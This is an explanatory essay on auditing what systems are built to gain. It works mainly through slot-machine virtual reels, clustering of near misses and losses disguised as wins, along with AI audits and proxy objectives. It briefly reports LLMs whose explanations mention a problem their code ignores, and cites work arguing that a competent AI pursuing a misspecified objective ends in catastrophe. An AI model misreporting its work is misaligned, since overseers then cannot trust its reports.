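# Auditing what a system is built to gain: when fair procedures hide exploitative payoffs

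## How a fair process can carry an exploitative payoff

An audit is a systematic examination of a product, process or organisation against expectations written down beforehand. Auditors examine company accounts, factories, slot machines, credit models and AI systems. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, calls those expectations "specified requirements", which are set before the auditor gathers information on how far the object meets them. If it meets them, an independent body can issue a certificate saying so. Every certificate has a scope, the range of objects or characteristics it covers.

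Writers on AI audits also specify a purpose. In *AI auditing*, Birhane and colleagues (2024) require that the assessor be independent of the engineers, that the target be a concrete system and that the audit serve accountability, but they leave the criteria open. Under *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for outside examination of the leading AI developers, auditors would verify the developers' own safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. On any of these definitions, an auditor can do honest, competent work and never ask what the system is for, because nobody wrote down an expectation about it. Ragnedda and Ruiu's central complaint in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (2026) is that an audit that starts after an institution has chosen the objective may certify that choice.

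A system's *mechanism* is the process that produces outcomes, such as a random draw, a prediction model or a price calculation. Its *payoff design* is the set of rules that turn outcomes into gains and losses for each party, and how the user sees those gains and losses. Its *objective* is the quantity that the builders set or trained it to maximize, such as revenue or minutes of use. A *procedural check* tests a property of the mechanism, such as whether draws are random, predictions are accurate or a model treats groups alike.

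### A wheel with ten slots

In an invented game, a wheel has ten equally likely slots and a spin costs $1. Design A pays $9 on one slot and nothing on the rest. Design B pays $4.50 on one slot and $0.50 on each of the other nine. The average payout is 1/10 × $9 = $0.90 under A and 1/10 × $4.50 + 9/10 × $0.50 = $0.90 under B. Both designs therefore have a *return to player*, the share of all money staked that a game pays back in the long run, of 90%. The operator keeps the remaining 10%, called the *hold*.

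| Per $1 spin | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each slot | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Return to player | 90% | 90% |
| Spins that pay something | 10% | 100% |
| Spins that leave the player with a profit | 10% | 10% |
| Net result of a losing spin | −$1.00 | −$0.50 |
| Standard deviation of the payout | $2.70 | $1.20 |

An auditor could record a hundred thousand spins and confirm that each slot comes up about a tenth of the time, that no spin predicts the next, that the wheel runs the same way for every customer, and that the payouts match the posted table and average about 90 cents. Both designs would pass all of these checks. The payout check covers only the arithmetic of the payoff design, and none of the checks tests whether players can recognise a losing spin.

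Suppose the operator of Design B flashes lights and plays a tune at every payout. After ten spins the player has heard ten tunes but has about a 26% chance of being ahead, the same as under Design A, because either design requires hitting the good slot at least twice. Each 50-cent payout that sets off the tune is a *loss disguised as a win*. Now suppose the operator keeps the same wheel and payout table but silently shows a net loss of 50 cents instead. Design B becomes a rather mild gamble, and a cautious player might well prefer it to Design A because it has smaller swings at the same average cost.

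The player's response matters as much as the display. Average loss is stake × hold × number of spins. Someone who stops after 100 spins loses $10 on average, and someone who stays for 400 spins because of the tunes loses $40. The return to player is 90% for both. Nobody can work out the $40 from the certificate, because the number of spins is not a property of the wheel.

A user's result depends on the mechanism, the payoffs, the presentation and the user's response. An auditor who certifies only the mechanism leaves the operator free to arrange the payoffs and presentation to produce whichever response is most profitable. The same question arises with a real slot machine, where it matters which of these factors the certificate covers.

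Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) give an extreme example of this separation in their satire *A Mulching Proposal*. A fictional company uses an algorithm to pick out elderly people with few social ties, whom drones then collect for rendering into food. Researchers audit the algorithm for demographic fairness and find that it selects 44.6% of white cisgender men but as few as 0.7% of people in another group. The engineers add data on 3,000 more people, after which the rates for all groups lie between 41.2% and 56.9%. The rate for white cisgender men stays at 44.6%, so the engineers make the system fair by selecting more people from every other group. To meet the requirements of transparency and accountability, the company gives each victim a list of the variables behind the decision and ten seconds to object. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) extends the satire to language models, with a selection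 model that each society can steer toward its own values. Satire is not evidence of how often such things happen, but it does show that a system can meet requirements for fairness, transparency and accountability while its purpose is indefensible, because none of the three refers to the purpose.

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that the choice of a system's objective is already a policy decision, and that treating it as a fixed technical specification only protects it from scrutiny. Some object that auditors should assess systems without examining their purposes, and leave policy to others. Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that auditors should not replace legislators or courts. Their argument seems right, and auditors need to do fairly little to follow it. They have to identify the objective and say who chose it before anyone argues about whether it is acceptable.

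### What makes a payoff exploitative

"Exploitative" is a moral term, so an auditor needs a way to test for it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them, but philosophers disagree about what makes the advantage unfair. In a stock example, a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker knows the price and is better off for paying it, yet the seller still seems to have done something wrong. An unequal split of the gains does not explain why, because if the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, nearly all the gain goes to the hiker. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed comparing the price with the one a competitive market would produce, free of undue pressure and unequal information. But pressure and unequal information are not always unfair. People who forget their lunch will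 pay more for a sandwich, and universities charge for knowing things that students do not. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that a system is exploitative just because its users are ignorant or under pressure.

American consumer law is more workable. The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 allows a regulator to call conduct abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term, or if it takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the company to act in those interests. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the act, published its *Policy Statement on Abusive Acts or Practices* in 2023. One method it gives for judging unreasonable advantage is to ask whether the company would have gained the same benefit without the consumer's weakness. Enforcers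 need not prove that the company caused a gap in understanding, or that most customers shared it.

The CFPB no longer follows the statement. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists it among the withdrawn documents, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) dates the announcement to 12 May 2025 and says the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The act is still in force. Regardless of the withdrawal, the counterfactual question is a good one to ask outside finance, where the act never applied.

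*Exploitative Innovation* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2016) models a market in which each firm charges a visible upfront price and an additional price, such as an overdraft fee or the cost of printer cartridges. Naive buyers compare only upfront prices unless a firm tells them about the additional prices, in which case they compare totals. A firm can spend money on improving its product or on finding a way to raise the additional price. Where competition can push upfront prices down freely, the two investments earn the same. An extra $10 of value that rivals cannot copy brings in almost $10 per customer, and so does an extra $10 on the additional price. Where upfront prices have hit a floor, as the paper argues they have for credit cards and bank accounts, raising the additional price is often more profitable than improving the product, and it can be profitable even when every rival copies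 the method.

A seller can profit by improving a product or by hiding a charge, so profit alone doesn't show which it did. Informing buyers reveals the difference, because they will still pay for extra value, whereas a hidden charge gives the seller no advantage over rivals once everyone compares total prices.

A payoff design is *exploitative* if the operator gains from losses that users misperceive, cannot avoid or would refuse if they understood them. To test for this, an auditor identifies the loss and the baseline for measuring it, shows that the operator's gain comes out of that loss, and then corrects the misunderstanding or provides an alternative to see how much of the gain remains. On the wheel, this could mean replacing the tune with a plain display of the net result. If the average session then drops from 400 spins to 100, the operator's takings drop from $40 to $10, and the other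 $30 depended on misperception. If informed players still average 400 spins, misperception was not the source of the money. They may be buying an evening's entertainment for $40, or they may want to stop and be unable to. If they are unable to stop, a spending limit that they set in advance would be a better remedy to test than more information. Likewise, lowering the price of water for the desert hiker would take a second seller rather than more information.

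Many bad bargains pass this test, as they should. Design A is more than twice as variable as Design B, but a player who can see that is taking the risk knowingly. A wheel that returned 70% would cost players three times as much per spin as either design, but if they understood the figure and were free not to play, it would be expensive, not exploitative.

The hardest part to establish is what users understood. The CFPB was willing to infer that people lacked understanding when they accepted material costs for little or no benefit. That inference is often fair for a loan but shaky for a game, because the benefit of a game is enjoyment, which does not appear in a payout table.

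### Three kinds of failure

Users can also get poor results from a system that nobody designed to exploit them, and the fix depends on which of three things has gone wrong.

*The objective is opposed to users.* The system does what its operator wants, and users lose money, time or something else they value when it succeeds. Examples are the wheel's owner who adjusts the tunes to lengthen sessions and a lender that ranks applicants by expected collections with no regard to whether they can afford the loan. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), an influential taxonomy of AI failures, excludes such cases because it covers only accidents, meaning unintended harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes the fuller wording, in which a designer has some aim in mind and the system produces "harmful and unexpected results". Losses that an operator expects and books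 as revenue are not accidents in that sense.

*The objective is a poor proxy for a good one.* A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Many US health systems used an algorithm that predicted patients' future spending to find those who needed extra care. As Zhang and Coston (2026) recount in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, its cost predictions appeared well calibrated by race, yet Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Checking the predictions against spending would have revealed little wrong, because the health system had historically spent less on Black patients with comparable illnesses. According to Ragnedda and Ruiu, a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of patients selected for support from 17.7% to 46.5%.

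A model can also predict the wrong quantity when the recorded variable is the right one. A child-welfare agency deciding whether to investigate a report wants to know the risk to the child if it does nothing. Statisticians write this as E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention, given what the agency knows. The agency's records instead reflect E[Y | X], the expected outcome when the agency has already stepped in for some of the children. A model trained on those records will rate the cases where stepping in helped as low-risk. Zhang and Coston asked 11 large language models to write code for such problems. Without guidance, the newer models handled the issue correctly in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare ones. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, the share of correct code rose to 99–100%. In 57% of the newer models' unguided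 child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not handle it, so an auditor has to read the code as well as the documentation.

*The objective is sound and the system pursues it badly.* American forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to weigh whether a suspect's DNA is present in a crime-scene sample. The aim is unobjectionable, and the concern is how well the software handles difficult samples. Before using it, a laboratory has to test it and establish the range of samples on which it performs acceptably. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) studied five of these test reports and found that all five could count as compliant with the national standard. The people who wrote the standard had wanted laboratories to restrict the software's use wherever it failed, but the laboratories avoided describing errors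 as failures and set no such restrictions. The paper examined reports rather than casework, so it provides evidence of poor checking but does not show how often the software misleads a court.

One way to tell the three apart is to ask what would happen to users if the system became better at its objective. They would lose more if the objective is opposed to their interests and gain if it is sound. If it is a proxy, they may gain at first, then lose once the system is capable enough to reach cases where the proxy and the real aim diverge. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves an extreme version of the proxy case for advanced AI. Under the paper's conditions, pursuing a fixed, misspecified objective ends in catastrophe because the system is competent, while limiting its capabilities by the right amount yields valuable results.

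More accuracy can fix a system that pursues its aim badly, but not one whose aim is opposed to users' interests, which requires changing the payoffs or the operator's incentives. A poor proxy needs a new target. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) similarly notes that a prediction model may be unfair because of its target, its data or a decision that the designers never modelled. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also warns against blaming the objective before tracing a failure to its source. The categories can blur over time. If an operator learns that a proxy is hurting users and keeps it because it is profitable, the problem is no longer only one of measurement.

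To audit a system's objective, the auditor first checks the certificate and its scope, then recomputes the payoff as users encounter it. The auditor next works out what the system maximises, whether the system is a credit score, a price rule, the prices of a whole market, an AI assistant or a feed. Documents and access to the system settle this where available; otherwise the auditor has to rely on observed behaviour. The auditor then measures what users gain or lose, chooses a standard and writes the verdict.

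## Read what the certificate covers

A casino can truthfully tell its customers that an independent laboratory has certified its slot machines. To find out what the certification covers, an auditor lists each claim in the certificate, matches it to a component of the machine, and notes which components have no claim. The auditor also needs the standard that the certificate names, because it contains most of the detail.

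Gaming Laboratories International (GLI) is a private company that tests gambling equipment. Under the certification scheme that GLI (2026) revised in June, a manufacturer names the jurisdictions where it wants approval, and GLI tests one or more samples of the product against those jurisdictions' rules. GLI then issues a letter covering the product type. The scheme does not require later checks on machines in casinos, though manufacturers must report changes and keep their advertising within the certificate's scope. An auditor should therefore record the product version, the jurisdiction, the edition of the rules and the date before reading any test results, then check that the machines on the floor match.

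### What the laboratory tests

The Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario (AGCO) regulates the province's casinos. Its *Casino Electronic Gaming Devices and Gaming Systems Minimum Technical Standards* (2019) require the random number generator, the hardware or software that picks each outcome, to produce numbers that are uniform, independent and unpredictable.

Uniform means that every number in the range is equally likely. The usual check is a chi-squared test. Suppose a reel has 64 positions and the laboratory records 64,000 draws, so that it expects each position 1,000 times. For each position it squares the gap between the observed count O and the expected count E, divides by E, and adds up the 64 results:

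χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

A perfect generator scores about 63 on average and goes above 82.5 only 5% of the time, so 82.5 is the pass mark at 95% confidence. A single position that came up 1,200 times would add 40 to the score, and the generator would very probably fail.

A generator that repeatedly counted from 1 to 64 would pass that test, so laboratories also look at the order of the draws. The Saskatchewan Liquor and Gaming Authority's slot machine rules, *Integrity Certification Requirements* (2006), list fourteen tests at 99% confidence, including a runs test for recurring patterns and a serial correlation test for dependence on the previous game.

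Numbers can pass every statistical test and still come from a formula that an outsider could reconstruct. AGCO therefore requires software generators to be cryptographically strong, so that nobody can work out the next number from the earlier ones. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Proposed Amendments to Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2025) would set a similar requirement for machines approved from 2027. A certified generator may still need to be tested again. The grounds listed in GLI (2016) include a change of microprocessor and numbers outside the range previously tested.

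The machine then has to turn numbers into symbols. In Ontario an independent reviewer reads the source code to check that no other routine alters a number between the generator and the result. The size of the bet and the player's history must not influence the draw, and the machine must not change its behaviour because it has been paying out too much or too little.

The designer calculates the certified return to player from the prizes and their probabilities, as for the invented ten-slot wheel. AGCO requires a return of at least 85% for every bet the game offers. The machine checks its critical software each time it starts, and a central system can compare a hash, a short fingerprint of the code, with the approved version's hash.

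| Claim | Component | Evidence | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws are uniform, independent and unpredictable | Random number generator | Statistical tests and design review | Which symbols the numbers stand for |
| The draw alone decides the result | Map from numbers to symbols | Source code review | How many numbers each symbol gets |
| The game returns at least 85% | Prizes and their probabilities | Calculation | What a player loses in an evening |
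| The machine runs approved software | Stored programs | Fingerprint comparison | Whether the approved design misleads players |

None of these tests involves a player. Nobody has to measure what people believe about their odds, how long the display keeps them playing, or how they respond to losses disguised as wins. The odds can also stay hidden, because Ontario makes manufacturers disclose the odds of the top prize only if they are longer than 17 million to 1.

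AGCO does regulate some aspects of presentation. Displays must not mislead, games must not encourage players to raise their bets, and words such as "Due" and "Overdue" are banned because they suggest that a win is more likely than it is. But a manufacturer that changes only the symbols and sounds of an approved game has to notify the regulator rather than seek a new approval, because AGCO considers such products low risk. That reasoning is fair for the random draw but less convincing for the payoff design, as the tunes on the ten-slot wheel showed.

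### A reel with more stops than the player can see

An old mechanical slot machine had about 22 stops on each reel, and each stop was equally likely to land on the payline, the line across the window where winning combinations must appear. Three reels with 22 stops each gave 10,648 combinations. A patient player could count the symbols as they went by and estimate the odds.

In most later machines the computer draws from a longer list, called a virtual reel, and the physical reel only displays the result. Harrigan (2007), in *Slot Machines*, sets out the list for one reel of a sample game, with 64 virtual stops behind 22 visible ones. A spin of that reel works as follows:

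1. The generator picks a whole number from 1 to 64, each equally likely.
2. The software looks up the visible stop for that number. Number 20 leads to a double 7, the top symbol. Numbers 16 to 19 all lead to the blank on one side of it, and 21 to 24 all lead to the blank on the other side.
3. The reel turns to that stop, and the player sees it on the payline with its neighbours above and below.

Counting up the whole list gives two quite different reels:

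| Symbol | Visible stops (of 22) | Share | Virtual stops (of 64) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double 7 | 2 | 9.1% | 2 | 3.1% |
| Single 7 | 3 | 13.6% | 3 | 4.7% |
| Triple bar | 2 | 9.1% | 6 | 9.4% |
| Double bar | 2 | 9.1% | 10 | 15.6% |
| Single bar | 2 | 9.1% | 14 | 21.9% |
| Blank | 11 | 50.0% | 29 | 45.3% |

The double 7 lands on the payline about a third as often as the visible reel suggests, and the difference compounds across three reels. The visible stops suggest that three double 7s will come up in 8 of 10,648 spins, or 1 in 1,331. But the virtual reels have two, two and three double 7s, so the actual chance is 12 in 262,144, or about 1 in 21,845.

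Harrigan (2007), in *Slot machine structural characteristics*, calculated that the whole game would return 185% of the stake on a one-coin bet and 297% on a three-coin bet if its odds matched the visible reels. The true returns are 85.6% and 92.5%. A player who did the same calculation would realise that no casino could offer such a game, but would be no closer to knowing the true odds.

This machine would rightly pass the laboratory's tests. Over 64,000 spins, the tester would expect about 2,000 double 7s on the payline of the first reel and find roughly that many. The visible reel implies about 5,800, but no test uses that figure. AGCO requires every *virtual* stop to have the same probability and lead to a symbol on the reel. To see how many virtual stops each symbol gets, an auditor needs the game's PAR sheet, the manufacturer's specification of its reels, odds and prizes.

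The order of the stops matters too. The designer of the sample game put four virtual blanks on each side of each double 7, the top symbol. As a result, a double 7 stops just above the payline in 8 spins out of 64, just below it in another 8, and on it in only 2. The player sees one somewhere in the window in 28% of spins, about what they would expect from an ordinary 22-stop reel (27%). But only a ninth of those appearances are on the payline, compared with a third on an ordinary reel.

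Placing blanks around a valuable symbol in this way is called *clustering*. Harrigan illustrates it with a section of an actual 72-stop reel. The top symbol sits at virtual stop 29, with five blanks before it (24 to 28) and five after it (30 to 34). In 72 spins, the symbol lands on the payline once on average, just below it five times, and just above it five times. Ten of its eleven appearances contribute to a *near miss*, a losing result displayed to look close to a win.

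### Where Nevada drew the line

Inge Telnaes, who invented the virtual reel, was open about its appeal. His patent, granted in 1984, describes a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has". By 1997, more than 80% of machines with spinning reels used the method, according to an article by a gaming-laboratory executive that Harrigan quotes.

Nevada's State Gaming Control Board had approved virtual reels in 1983, after a hearing whose transcript Harrigan examined. A company called Elsinore had been testing 44 nickel machines at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with 88 virtual stops on each reel. Its president, Bob Maxey, argued that the longer reels made a $2,500 jackpot possible. He was right about the arithmetic. That prize is 50,000 nickels, and on three ordinary 22-stop reels the rarest combination comes up once in 10,648 spins. At a nickel a spin, the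 jackpot alone would pay out more than four times what players put in. With 88 stops per reel, the rarest combination comes up once in 681,472 spins, and the same prize costs about 7% of the stakes.

Colin Foster of Casino Electronics had looked at one of these machines and wrongly concluded that the casino had made a mistake in offering so much, so he told his mother-in-law to play it. At the hearing he said that Elsinore owed them their money back.

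Bally, then one of the largest manufacturers, made the argument that matters most for an auditor. Alan Maiss, the president of its Nevada distributor, conceded in a letter that the machine's randomness and theoretical percentage were probably fine, but objected that "from a visual standpoint, it is misleading to the slot machine player". A reel that shows four sevens but lands on a seven only as often as if it had one misleads players even if every draw is fair. Maiss added that Bally would design such machines itself if the Board approved them.

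Ray Pike, a lawyer for the manufacturer IGT, worried about jackpot symbols that appeared next to the payline far more often than on it. He called them phantom symbols and thought they were false advertising. The Board assured him that Elsinore's machines did not do this. He then said that if phantom symbols were allowed, IGT would certainly want to offer them, because they gave a competitive advantage and left the random selection on the payline intact. His comments show how a fair draw can coexist with a misleading display, and why a company with doubts about the practice would adopt it anyway.

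One Board member, Hyte, said there might be "a perception problem, not necessarily a deception problem". He thought video machines were worse and opposed posting the odds, preferring to rely on the approval process. The vote was unanimous.

The question came back in 1988 and 1989 because of the manufacturer Universal. Its software first determined whether a spin had won. If it had lost, the software chose a losing combination to show from a separate table, often one with high-paying symbols on the payline. The Nevada Gaming Commission ruled this "secondary decision" unacceptable and made Universal refit all its machines. During the same hearings Ed Allen, the head of the state's gaming laboratory, testified that other manufacturers clustered blanks around their jackpot symbols. The Commission did not act on this. The regulation it wrote afterwards prohibits a variable secondary decision that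 affects the result shown to the player, and as of 2006 it contained no reference to virtual reels or clustering.

Regulators had a reason for treating the two methods differently. Universal's software replaced one losing result with another after the draw, so the player did not see what the generator had picked. With clustering, the display follows directly from the draw, and Allen stressed that the machines still chose each stop at random. The distinction is also easy to enforce, since a reviewer only has to look for code that intervenes between the draw and the display. A great deal of equipment was also at stake by 1989. Commissioner Lewis said near misses were present in nearly every machine on every casino floor in Nevada, and hoped the Commission would not tinker with the system.

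The Board's lawyer also argued that manufacturers had needed near misses to offer better jackpots, which was half right at best. Making the top symbol rare does tend to increase near misses if its neighbours keep an ordinary share of the virtual stops. In the sample game, spreading the 29 virtual blanks evenly among the 11 visible ones would still put a double 7 next to the payline about five times for every time on it. But the designer could instead give the four blanks beside the double 7s one virtual stop each and move the rest elsewhere. This would reduce the ratio from the sample game's eight to two, as on an ordinary reel, without changing any symbol's probability, any prize or the return to player.

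Manufacturers also did not always use the long odds for large prizes. Harrigan found jackpot amounts for four games. The odds of winning these jackpots ranged from 1 in 46,656 to 1 in 262,144, but none paid more than 1,000 credits on a one-coin bet. An ordinary three-reel machine could pay that much once in 10,648 spins at a cost of about 9% of the stakes.

The rule that came out of the Universal case protects the integrity of the draw. It does very little about Maiss and Pike's complaint, because under either method the designer decides how often players see a near miss.

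### What the rules say about near misses now

Ontario allows clustering up to a limit. On a single-line game, AGCO lets the top symbol appear in full next to the payline at most 12 times, on average, for each time it lands on the payline. An ordinary reel with one row visible above the payline and one below has a ratio of 2. The sample reel has a ratio of 8 and the 72-stop reel a ratio of 10, both within the limit. A certificate of compliance with this rule means that near misses of this type are at most six times as common, relative to hits, as on an ordinary reel.

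The limit also applies only to symbols off the payline. Suppose the top symbol has 8 of the 64 virtual stops on each of the first two reels and 1 of 64 on the third. The jackpot would come up once in 4,096 spins on average, while two top symbols followed by a miss would come up about once in 65, or 63 times for every jackpot. These near misses would involve no secondary decision and would not breach the ratio. AGCO could still object under its general rule against displaying a reel spin in a misleading manner, but a laboratory cannot settle that question by counting because it requires judgment.

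An auditor should not rely on headings, as Saskatchewan's clause shows. Under the title *No "Near Miss"*, SLGA prohibits the secondary decision. Clustering, which needs no secondary decision, still produces games in which the top symbol rarely lands on the payline but frequently appears above or below it, although SLGA says the prohibition would eliminate such games. An accurate entry in the auditor's list would read "no substitution of losing results after the draw".

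GLI certificates do not all rest on the same near-miss rule, because the company tests against the requirements of the chosen jurisdiction. GLI also publishes its own device standard, GLI-11, now in version 3.0. According to the revision notes to an older edition, GLI removed a ratio of 9:1 from the near-miss rule because it "inhibited one type of technology disproportionately to all the others". This reason is about fairness between manufacturers, not about players. Anyone who sees GLI-11 on a certificate needs to check the edition before assuming that any numerical limit applied.

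The Nevada Gaming Control Board's December 2025 draft rules require any reel symbol shown to the player to be available for selection. A symbol with one chance in 64 meets that requirement, as does one with two chances in 22. The Board's *Adoption of Technical Standard 1* (2026) put the final version into effect on 13 March, and the Board proposed further revisions in September. Australia and New Zealand's broader 2007 standard, which Harrigan quotes, prohibits misleading displays, such as improperly indicating a near miss. That wording covers the display itself, but someone has to decide what "improperly" means, and the Dolphin Treasure judgment shows how hard it can be to win such an argument in court.

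### Whether near misses keep people playing

Clustering matters because near misses can keep people playing. The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed in 1953 that almost hitting the jackpot makes a person more likely to play again, and pointed out that near misses cost the machine's owner nothing. Several experiments support him. Harrigan reports that Strickland and Grote (1967) found significantly longer play when near misses were more common, Kassinove and Schare (2001) found that near misses affected persistence, and Côté and colleagues (2003) found longer play on actual video lottery terminals.

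Other results support the theory less well. In a roulette experiment by Chantal and Vallerand (1996), people persisted longer when 30% of results were near misses, but no longer at 45% than with none. Some researchers suggest that players stop believing a signal they see too often. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since researchers can always attribute a null result to a rate that was too high or too low. Ghezzi, Wilson and Porter (2006) ran three experiments on simulated slot machines and concluded that the effect was "either terribly elusive or overstated". Their results don't clearly refute the theory, because participants played for points and, in the first two experiments, won 40% of the time, far more than on a real machine.

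Harrigan's two papers from 2007 contradict each other about whether Reid (1986) found longer play in an experiment.

There is better evidence that near misses *feel* different. All the participants in a study by Dixon and Schreiber (2004) rated them as closer to a win than other losses, and gamblers in an Australian focus group said they kept playing because a win seemed imminent. But feeling close to a win doesn't necessarily make people play longer, and people are often wrong about why they kept playing.

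These slot machine experiments also used near misses on the payline, typically two matching symbols and then a different one. Clustering produces near misses with symbols above and below the line, and Harrigan knew of no published study of that kind. Applying the results to clustered reels is therefore a fairly large extrapolation.

The claim that near misses prolong play is therefore plausible but unproven, and the case for clustering in particular is weak. These experiments are also at least twenty years old, so no auditor should base a finding of harm on them alone. A trial on the machine in question would help. Because a designer can move the virtual blanks without changing any prize or probability, an operator could run clustered and unclustered versions side by side, with the same return and jackpot, and compare how many spins players make with their own money. Until someone does that,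 the auditor can record the near-miss ratio and whether it is within the legal limit, and should mark its effect on players as untested.

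## Recompute the payoff as the user meets it

The laboratory calculates only the return to player. From the same reels, prizes and odds, an auditor can also calculate how often the machine plays a celebration, how often a spin leaves the player better off, and what an hour of play costs. But finding out how players interpret the celebrations requires experiments.

### A game small enough to write out

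Modern video slot machines let a player bet on several *paylines*, straight or zigzag paths across the screen that pay if matching symbols land along them, at once. Real games have hundreds of millions of possible results, so Harrigan, Dixon and colleagues designed a game with only 36 in *The maximum rewards at the minimum price* (2011). Two of its reels have three symbols and the third has four, which gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 equally likely results. For each credit bet on a line, three apples pay 2 credits, three bananas pay 4 and three cherries pay 25.

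To rebuild the game, the auditor lists all 36 results, adds up the prizes on the lines that the player has bought, and compares each total with the stake. Any single line wins in four of the 36 results and pays 2 + 2 + 4 + 25 = 33 credits for 36 staked, a return of 91.7%. Each extra line adds another 36 credits of stakes and another 33 of prizes, so the return cannot change. The number of spins that pay something does change:

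| Lines bought, one credit each | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits staked over 36 spins | 36 | 72 | 108 | 144 | 180 |
| Credits paid | 33 | 66 | 99 | 132 | 165 |
| Return to player | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Spins that pay something | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Spins that pay less than the stake | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| Spins that pay at least the stake | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
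| Net loss in credits | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

(The paper prints the net loss as 4 to 20 credits, but its own totals for stakes and prizes give 3 to 15.)

With five lines, 18 of every 36 spins pay something. Thirteen of those return only 2 or 4 credits on a stake of 5, which is a loss disguised as a win if the machine signals a win. The other five make a profit, one more than with a single line, but the average loss is five times as large.

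Harrigan and colleagues then tried a commercial machine, Money Storm, which Ontario had approved. It has 20 paylines and takes one to five credits on each, at 2 cents a credit. In one spin that they describe, the player bets 40 cents across all 20 lines and nine of the lines pay 2 credits each. The player gets 36 cents back, and the machine plays celebratory music for a loss of 4 cents. When the player loses all 40 cents, it stays silent. The researchers recorded 5,000 spins at each of two settings:

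| 5,000 spins on Money Storm | 1 line | 20 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Full losses | 4,229 | 2,608 |
| Losses disguised as wins | 0 | 1,483 |
| Other winning spins | 771 | 909 |
| Hit frequency (spins that pay something) | 15.4% | 47.8% |
| Return to player | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Net loss | $9.50 | $189.92 |

At the 20-line setting, 1,483 of the 2,392 hits, or 62%, lost money.

The exact match between the two returns is partly luck. In the 36-outcome game, a return measured over 5,000 one-line spins would typically be off by about six percentage points, and there is no reason to expect a much smaller error for Money Storm. An auditor should take the return from the design documents and use test spins to estimate hit frequencies, which 5,000 spins measure to within about one percentage point.

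Extra lines bring some real wins. *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) analysed all 259,440,000 possible results of another game, Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, using design documents obtained through a freedom of information request. Moving from one line to 15 raised the share of spins that paid something from 5.1% to 32.6%. Real wins rose from 5.1% to 14.2% of spins, and disguised losses made up the other 18.4%. A player who buys every line for the frequent small wins therefore gets some of what they pay for.

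Partial returns also occur in roulette, where they can be very common depending on how people bet, according to *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*. Someone who puts £1 on red and £2 on a single black number gets back £2 of the £3 staked whenever red comes up. A roulette wheel doesn't play a tune when this happens, as a slot machine does, so nothing disguises the loss.

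### What an hour costs

For an hour of play, the loss formula from the ten-slot wheel becomes

stake per spin × hold × spins per hour.

Dixon and colleagues report that gamblers spin about once every three to six seconds, which is 600 to 1,200 spins an hour. With Money Storm's measured hold of 9.5%, the cost is:

| Bet | Stake per spin | Cost at 600 spins an hour | Cost at 1,200 spins an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
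| One credit on one line | $0.02 | $1.14 | $2.28 |
| One credit on each of 20 lines | $0.40 | $22.80 | $45.60 |
| Five credits on each of 20 lines | $2.00 | $114.00 | $228.00 |

The return to player is the same in all six cases, although the most expensive hour costs 200 times as much as the cheapest. Many of the 180 Australian players interviewed by Livingstone and colleagues (2008) said they usually bet as in the middle row, with the minimum credits on the maximum number of lines. This bet feels cautious because it stakes the least per line, but it costs 20 times the machine's minimum bet.

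At a return of 90.5%, someone who stakes $20 once gets back about $18 on average. In practice players bet their payouts again, so in an hour of 600 spins at 40 cents each, they stake $240. Someone who plays until the $20 is gone will last about 53 minutes on average, or 26 at the faster speed.

The formula also shows what a regulator could change. Harrigan and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharpe and colleagues (2005), who modified real machines to spin more slowly, take only smaller banknotes or accept a lower maximum bet. Of these changes, they thought only cutting the maximum bet from $10 to $1 was likely to reduce harm. An audit should take stakes and speeds from the machine's own records where the operator keeps them, since a typical range from the literature may not fit the game.

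These costs are averages, and few sessions land on them. *Volatility* is the spread of results around the average, usually measured by the standard deviation. Over a session of n spins, the average loss grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n. The payout table of the 36-outcome game gives a standard deviation of 4.15 credits for a one-line spin and 8.96 for a five-line spin. An hour of 600 spins then looks like this:

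| 600 spins, one credit a line | 1 line | 5 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 50 credits | 250 credits |
| Standard deviation | 102 credits | 219 credits |
| Chance of finishing ahead | about 30% | about 13% |

The five-line player sees four and a half times as many paying spins but is less than half as likely to finish the hour ahead. The stake is five times as large, but the swings only about double because results on different lines partly cancel out.

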